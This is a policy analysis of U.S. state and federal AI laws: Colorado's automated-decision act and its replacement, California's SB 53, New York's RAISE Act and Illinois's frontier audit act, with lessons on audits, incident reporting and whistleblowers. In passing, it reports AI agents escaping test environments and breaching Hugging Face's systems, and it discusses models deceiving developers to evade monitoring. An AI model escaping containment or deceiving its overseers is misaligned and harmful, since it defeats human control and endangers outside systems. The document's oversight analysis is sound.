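A rejected tenant will be able to ask for the score's name, its developer and the sources of its data. If the score relied on somebody else's eviction record, she will be able to have the error corrected and ask a person to reconsider the decision. But the landlord will no longer have to explain the main reasons for its decision, and neither the landlord nor the vendor will have to check whether the score causes black applicants to be rejected more often than white ones.

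Some parts of the new act are stronger. The old act did not define human review, while the new one requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not simply default to the software's output. The new act also confirms that developers can share liability with deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the act has no exemption for small companies, and contrasts it with California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day and cover only systems that decide without human involvement.

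Weiser remains the only enforcer. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For 2026–27 the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that an agency with so little capacity will do little enforcement. From January 2028 the department must report each year how many actions it has filed and how many cure periods it has offered. That duty expires with the cure period on January 1, 2030, because both are in the same subsection, so the act guarantees only two reports.

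### Business and civil society on the replacement

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) called the new law a "business-friendly framework", but business groups objected to the rules that Weiser drafted for it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the rules went beyond the statute and asked for at least 12 months to comply after their final publication. Chung's order may already give companies some of that time. Weiser had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber fairly answered that such a promise would not bind him later.

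Civil society groups also accepted the new law. Witnesses from the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified for the bill, according to the hearing record (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). They may have preferred modest rights that people could use to a stronger law that legislators kept postponing. In October, EPIC and two other consumer and children's groups asked Weiser for stronger rules. He has to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, but does not appear to have finished as of early December.

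### Did the design fail, or the politics?

The best evidence against the design is Weiser's criticism. He is hard to dismiss as an opponent of regulation, because he was a Democrat who would have enforced the act, and EPIC lists him among 40 attorneys general who opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Polis supported that ban. The act also covered eight fields at once, so hospitals, banks, landlords, schools and software companies all had reasons to want changes. A bill that began with hiring alone would have had fewer opponents.

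But the politics made the design look worse than it was. Officials expected amendments, so Weiser wrote no rules. Companies therefore could not tell what reasonable care required, and xAI could argue that the act was too vague to enforce. The 20 months between Polis's signature and the original start date gave opponents time to organise, and the delay to June 2026 gave them more. Some of the complaints would also apply to almost any state law. Virginia's narrower bill failed over its burden on companies, and business groups again asked for more time after Colorado removed the duties they disliked most.

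The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal but did not determine what replaced the act, because the work group had published its narrower framework three weeks before xAI sued. Legislators also had only until their session ended in mid-May to change the act before it was due to take effect in June.

Politics seems the better explanation for the repeal, but the design might still have failed. Companies might have filled their assessments with boilerplate, and few might have reported their own discrimination to the attorney general. The closest thing to a test of the design is a separate Colorado law from 2021, which prohibits insurers from using algorithms and outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate. It covers only one industry, and the state's insurance commissioner has written its rules for one type of insurance at a time. Both AI acts left it in place.

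## How the frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 are built

While Colorado's legislators were still trying to repair their act, California was working on a law about catastrophic risks from frontier models that would not cover everyday decisions about jobs or housing. Its first attempt failed too, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have regulated how developers build and release models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that replaced it, lists the main duties. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before it started training a model and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, and it could not have released a model that posed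 an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to adopting a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could overlook smaller ones that are just as dangerous.

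That last objection probably did not matter much, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which targets the same very large models and exempts their smaller developers from the main duties. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers to make their models reasonably safe, while SB 53 requires them to explain how they manage the risk.

### One template, three legislatures

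After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 put many of the group's recommendations into law. The Senate passed an early version of the bill 37–0, and in July an Assembly committee added another of the recommendations, an annual third-party audit. The audits were to start in 2030 because the committee thought the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow.

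By September the bill no longer required audits. The same committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists more than a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Two tech industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while CalChamber and TechNet wanted amendments. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, supported it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

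New York's law lost more of its original requirements. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, wrote in a memo that AI labs should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators removed the third-party review and the employee protections before they passed the bill in June 2025.

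Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act on it. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass a second one with agreed changes. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the replacement in March 2026.

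Hochul's reason, given in her signing memo, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This was a fair criticism of the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which was as open-ended as Colorado's duty of reasonable care. But an earlier draft also required safety protocols detailed enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. The replacement has no such requirement, so it is vaguer in this respect.

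Illinois copied the same template but restored the audits. Its House still passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as broadly bipartisan.

The bill's contents probably explain that vote. It would bind a handful of companies, nearly all based in other states, and California already required them to do most of the same things. It would place no requirements on hospitals, landlords or cities, whose complaints about cost had helped stop the impact assessment bills. Developers would pay the state's administrative costs, private citizens could not sue, and audits would not start until 2028. The timing probably helped too, since the House voted in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in Washington.

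| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
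| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes, with a right to sue | None in the act | Yes, without a new right to sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### Who is covered

In all three laws, any later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that somebody else trained with 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The company becomes a frontier developer, although it did less than a fifth of the computing.

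A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, not punish employees who raise concerns.

Both thresholds changed during the negotiations. The July version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. New York's original bill used spending on computing instead, and it also covered distilled models, smaller ones that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. The final act does not cover distilled models. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computing, so the omission makes Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models more realistic.

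A fixed number will also become outdated. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions. Under the final text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the Department of Technology recommends changes, starting by January 2027, and legislators decide whether to adopt them. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

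New York and Illinois deal with that problem more directly. From January 2027, no large developer may build or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Illinois must publish a list of the companies that file, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. New York had opened registration by November 2026, according to The Paypers. California has no such register.

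### The framework

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

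The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model inside the company. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

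The strongest part of the design is that a developer breaks the law if it breaks its own framework. But the developer also chooses what to promise, and it could be fined for breaking each specific promise it adds. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points to xAI, which complies with California's law through a framework that describes its practices in "cursory and general terms". Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to require more.

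New York's law gives regulators slightly more to enforce than California's does. The final text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules that require developers to report or publish more, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator will manage to police software companies in California very closely.

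None of the three laws prohibits releasing a dangerous model. A developer could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway without violating these laws, unless its own framework ruled out the release. SB 1047 and New York's original bill would both have made such a release illegal.

### Reports on each new model

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report can be very short, giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions, and the company's website and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The model cards that developers already publish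 are enough if they contain this information. Illinois also requires the risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify.

The public will learn much less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public. The change matters because the leading companies have unreleased models, and their staff may use a powerful model for months before anyone else does.

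Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### What counts as an incident

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident". The laws recognise four kinds:

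- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The first item was much broader in the July version of SB 53, which covered any unauthorized access to the weights. A developer would have had to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it. Under the final text, a developer whose entire frontier model was copied by a thief would not have to report it until someone was hurt, which would be too late for the report to be much use as an early warning. The fourth item is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed.

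California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when they have enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so they cannot extend the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. The same incident will usually fall under all three laws, so in practice developers will have to meet the 72-hour deadline from January 2027. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each law requires the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

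The reports stay confidential. Each state will publish an annual summary with anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders cannot yet tell from these summaries whether California has received any reports.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may know that a developer is ignoring its framework long before a state official does. California and Illinois therefore prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever reported a problem, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

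The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. California's legislators also removed protection for contractors, which an earlier version had included.

California's SB 53 contains the same internal reporting channel as Illinois's act, in nearly the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law. California's version is stronger because an employee there can sue and recover legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois's act creates no right to sue and sets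 no fine for retaliation, though it leaves the state's older Whistleblower Act in place.

New York's act has no such protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* quotes Bores explaining that state labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in question.

### Who can punish a developer

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the cuts, the maximum was $10 million in SB 53, and $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in New York's bill. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity or a regulator's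 displeasure will probably worry developers more than the fine.

One gap that has received less attention is that the penalty sections of all three laws apply only to *large* frontier developers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report a critical safety incident, but none of these laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

### The audit clause that came back

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year, from January 1, 2028, for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". An early draft of the RAISE Act contained an almost identical sentence, which the New York Legislature later dropped.

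The words cover less in Illinois, however, because the section around them has changed. New York's draft section required appropriate safeguards and prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Illinois's section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries about internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer published what it had to and did what it promised, but not whether the promises were adequate. The duties to report incidents and protect employees are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them, although an auditor can still check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

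The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the company's reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people involved, their methods and any conflicts of interest.

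The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. New York City's hiring law required no qualifications. But Illinois does not license auditors, and Bullock expects them to compete to give their customers the least trouble.

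Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still withhold trade secrets and other sensitive details. An Illinois official who doubts an audit may have to go to court to see the details needed to resolve that doubt. New York's draft would have allowed redactions in the officials' copy only where federal law required them. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

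### Washington's alternatives

The federal government tried to stop states from legislating during the same period. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies, including a litigation task force in the Justice Department, to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the agencies have to persuade courts to block one. The firm expected them to argue that published safety frameworks are compelled speech, much as xAI later argued about Colorado's act, and that one state's rules in effect govern a developer's models everywhere.

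According to Bullock, administration officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously after the Mythos announcement in April. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The administration relied on export controls because it had no law designed for the situation.

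Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered one that month in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give companies duties similar to California's and add federal auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now inside NIST, would become a separate agency with $100 million a year. It would license the auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for audits. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the federal auditors would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Bullock points out that the draft is unclear about what happens if the auditors find them inadequate.

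In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Bullock thinks courts would read this to cover all three frontier laws and several others, including Colorado's replacement act. He calls the draft the best federal framework so far, but thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block stronger state laws before 2030.

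He argues for federal auditors because the federal government has more capacity to write and enforce technical rules. That is a good reason to want a federal regime eventually, but the rules would take time. New York City took about 17 months to turn its hiring law into a final rule. At that pace, nearly half of the three years would pass before an agency finished its rules, and it would still have to license its first auditor.

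While Congress considered the draft, the White House obtained voluntary AI safety commitments from companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know all the standards. If they keep to the schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

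The November elections make a federal statute somewhat more likely. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Democrats can now insist that a federal statute preempt less state law, but they still need the signature of Trump, who has wanted to preempt more. Both sides now accept outside auditors in some form, which was not true when California dropped them in 2025.

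Smith also expects closer ties with Europe, where the duties apply to more models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU act with the California and New York laws as rules about assessing and disclosing risk, and presents Illinois's audits as the next step. That grouping understates the powers of the Commission, which can demand a developer's documents and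 evaluate a model itself.

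## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI laws

New York City's hiring law and Illinois's frontier law both require companies to hire an outside auditor every year and publish part of what the auditor finds. The city has enforced its law for more than three years, but the results are only a partial guide to what will happen in Illinois. Hiring software and frontier models differ in ways that make some of the city's problems less likely to recur and others harder to solve.

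### How the two fields differ

Thousands of employers in New York City may use software that scores applicants, and the city does not know which ones, but only a few companies build frontier models. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found twelve developers that had published a framework for managing catastrophic risk. One official could read them all in a week or two and would quickly notice if a major developer had none.

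The harms also differ. An auditor can count how many women a hiring tool rejected, even if the resulting ratio is imperfect. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people may never happen, and years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a developer's practices carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, five years will pass without one 95% of the time. If the chance were an alarming 10% a year, five years would still pass without one 59% of the time. A regulator cannot tell these two developers apart after five quiet years, so it has to judge their practices, and most of what it knows about those comes from the developers themselves.

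The frontier laws rightly put the main duties on developers. A developer holds the records of its own model, so an auditor does not need a third company's cooperation. Under New York City's law, which binds employers, auditors struggled to get data from the vendors that held it.

Finally, the federal government takes a strong interest in frontier models because of national security. It paid little attention to New York City's hiring law, but in 2026 it used export controls to force a model off the market and got the largest developers to promise audits. Federal officials have more expertise than the states, and they have more reason to override state laws on frontier models than they did on hiring.

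### Thresholds that companies cannot argue with

An employer in New York City can avoid an audit by giving a hiring score slightly less weight than its other criteria, and outsiders will not know. A frontier developer cannot avoid its obligations in a comparable way, because its computing bills show roughly how many operations it used and its accounts show its revenue. New York and Illinois also make large developers register, so a company missing from the list is either below a measurable threshold or breaking the law. Null compliance should therefore be much rarer under frontier AI laws.

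The city's test of whether a score outweighs every other criterion will still work in ten years, whatever software produces the score, but a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will not always identify the most dangerous models. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations with one that took 5 × 10^25 a year later, and the second would not count as a frontier model. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that the law calls for an annual review of its definitions, but legislators busy with other bills can leave the number unchanged.

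Revenue is also an imperfect measure because it doesn't include investment. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties.

### Reading a low incident count

Illinois employers sent the state no data on AI-scored interviews for three years, and the state could not tell whether they were exempt, unaware of the duty or avoiding it. California will soon face a similar problem. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents developers report, and the first count may well be very low.

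A low count of reported incidents would prove little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law's definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. California could therefore publish a count of zero for a year with dozens of escapes, even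 if every developer had obeyed the law.

Ignorance of the law is less likely to explain missing reports than it was in Illinois, since frontier developers employ lawyers who follow these statutes closely. But a developer may not know that an incident has happened. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and a model that does this well will leave little evidence of it.

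California will at least have other evidence to compare with the count of reported incidents. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken into its systems, whereas a rejected job applicant rarely knows that software was involved in the decision. The attorney general will also publish an anonymized annual report on whistleblower disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). If several employees report dangers in a year with no reported incidents, legislators will have a reason to ask why.

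Developers may also deliberately withhold information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if the penalty is smaller than the liability that disclosure would create. The paper concerns laws on training data, where a disclosure could help a copyright holder sue. Employers in New York City had a similar reason to withhold unfavourable bias audits. Developers have less reason to withhold safety incidents because the reports stay confidential, but they might still fear leaks or a regulator's follow-up questions.

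The remedy that would have helped in Illinois would be easier to apply in California. The state could require each large developer to sign a yearly statement of how many incidents it had, even if it had none, and how many near misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation for the lesson that near misses are often early warnings of later failures. In November 2026, California officials and outside experts recommended wider incident reporting, which could cover events like the Hugging Face breach, but legislators have not yet acted.

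### Who would notice a violation

New York City's consumer department waited for complaints about hiring tools and received two in two years. The frontier laws also depend heavily on informants, but theirs are better placed to notice violations. An engineer, for example, may know that her employer skipped a test it had promised to run. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that California lost some of this advantage when late amendments narrowed its whistleblower protections.

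Officials can also look for violations themselves, since they have so few companies to watch, but finding the expertise is difficult. Colorado's legislature budgeted two-fifths of one employee for its new law on automated decisions. An equally small budget for frontier models would be much worse, because reading a biological risk assessment takes scarcer skills than checking whether a company posted a notice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, covers how California should carry out SB 53. In a small encouraging sign, one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

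Bullock points out that the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules, so phrases such as "demonstrated competence" will have no official explanation. This is a weakness, but New York City's experience suggests that rulemaking can also weaken a law. The city's consumer department interpreted "substantially assist" in a way that left many employers outside the hiring law.

The size of the penalty also matters, for a reason that a formal model makes clear. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system and chooses both how much visible documentation to produce and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Its customers demand a minimum of documentation, and the company produces exactly that minimum. Its effort, up to the level that removes the risk entirely, follows a different formula:

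- effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through its own records and its customers' monitoring + exposure through independent audits)

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the company makes no effort, and the penalty and the cost both equal 1. Customers who cannot easily switch suppliers have little reason to monitor the product. In that case the exposure is 0.23, so the effort is also 0.23 and the chance of harm falls only to 0.37. They call this *proxy compliance*, because the paperwork is complete but the company has done less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Easier switching lowers the chance of harm to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

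Because the penalty multiplies everything else in the formula, cutting it to a tenth leaves the chance of harm at about 0.46, even with easy switching and strong audits. The numbers are illustrative, and frontier developers also worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Still, the model suggests that Illinois's audits will achieve less if fines are capped at $3 million for a company with billions in revenue.

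### Choosing, paying and pleasing the auditor

In New York City, employers choose and pay their auditors, and one auditor never published a failing mark. Illinois also lets developers choose and pay their auditors. The fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The small number of developers could make auditors even more dependent on their clients. An auditor of hiring tools who loses one client can look for another among thousands of employers. If six developers shared three auditors equally, each auditor would have two clients and lose half its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

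A shortage of auditors may also protect them from pressure by developers for a while. A developer that must hire an auditor by law and can find only two competent firms has little power to threaten to go elsewhere. This protection will weaken as more firms enter the market, so the state should set standards before then. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

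Illinois's audit is weaker than New York City's in one respect. The city prescribes a calculation, so readers can compare employers' ratios with each other or with the four-fifths threshold. Illinois's auditors mainly check whether a developer kept its own promises. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) warns that several developers' promises are too vague to audit, such as a statement that a company "may" seek advice from outside experts. A developer that made a few vague promises could therefore get a cleaner report than one that promised a great deal and missed a deadline.

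### Promises that change between audits

A developer may also rewrite its promises, and Zhu has measured how openly developers do so. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through them. He then checked whether each developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post, identified the changes that mattered.

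Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight pairs with such an account. For 64% of them, a reader could not have learned from the account alone which commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of these cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment. In the rest, 30% of all material changes, it gave no hint of the change. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

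When developers revised their frameworks, they materially changed 306 existing commitments, 75% of which became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers did not mention the change in 70% of cases when they weakened a commitment, compared with 52% when they strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold partly as AI that substantially sped up research compared with 2020–2024, such as by doubling its pace. A later version refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had sharpened its thresholds.

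These results need some caution because Zhu designed the coding rules himself, and language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks. The models often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, though the overall pattern held when different models did the coding. A weaker commitment is also not always worse, because a developer may drop a test it has found useless.

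SB 53 does not seem to have made the accounts clearer. The silent share was 60% in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed after, though with only eight pairs the increase could easily be chance. The law also requires too little to change much. A developer must publish the new framework and a justification, but the justification can be general and need not list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would satisfy this requirement, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

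An Illinois auditor who looks only at the current framework will treat it as the baseline, including any unannounced changes. New York City had a similar problem when employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the old ones disappeared. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its address or version label. Illinois could solve much of the problem by asking auditors to compare the framework at the start of the year with the one at the end and report every difference.

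The evidence on voluntary promises points the same way. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 study of the commitments that AI companies made to the White House, which found that partial compliance was widespread and that companies often reported through marketing material. This evidence shows how developers behave when they write the promise, report on it and decide what to mention, and the frontier laws leave most of that arrangement in place. It does not show that any developer has broken SB 53.

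### How much an auditor needs to see

Auditors in New York City complained mostly about missing data, but debate about frontier audits has focused on whether auditors may inspect a model's internal calculations or only send it questions. Developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or private information. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access matters compared with the amount of data an auditor can collect and the computing power available to analyse it.

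They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varied the three resources and measured how well each simulated auditor did on three tasks:

- To measure a fairness gap, the auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups. The researchers used 1,650 small models. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access.
- To detect manipulation, the auditor had to notice when a developer passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another. The researchers used 1,500 small models, and access to the models' internal calculations was decisive.
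- To detect lies, the auditor judged whether a language model's answer was false. The researchers used four large language models. Seeing one layer of internal calculations helped a great deal, and further layers added little.

The first result suggests that New York City's auditors were right to worry about data, because a bias audit can succeed without access to the software's internals. The second result is more important for frontier models, because a developer that wants to mislead an auditor can choose what the auditor sees, and deeper access makes this much easier to catch. Access, data and computing power can also partly replace one another, so a state could require more data or computing power where a developer has good reasons to protect its model's internals.

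The models in the first two tasks were tiny compared with a frontier model, and the researchers, unlike a real auditor, knew the right answers in advance. The results therefore support the idea that different tasks need different levels of access, but they are weaker evidence of how much access a frontier audit needs. Illinois's audit consists mostly of checking documents and controls, so access to the model's internals will matter less than if auditors had to judge whether the model was safe.

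The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how little access a developer may grant when no law sets the terms. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to more access, but a developer could make a long technical examination difficult by forbidding them to take notes.

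### Levels of assurance

People who read that a company "passed an audit" may assume that the auditors examined everything. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier audit to state how much confidence it justifies, and they define four levels of confidence. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they are frank about the field's limits.

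| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Model outputs, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months | Parts of the model's internals, training logs, computing records, safety documents; interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
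| 3: high | Several years | All models in full, any decision or process, with constant monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and physical sites, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

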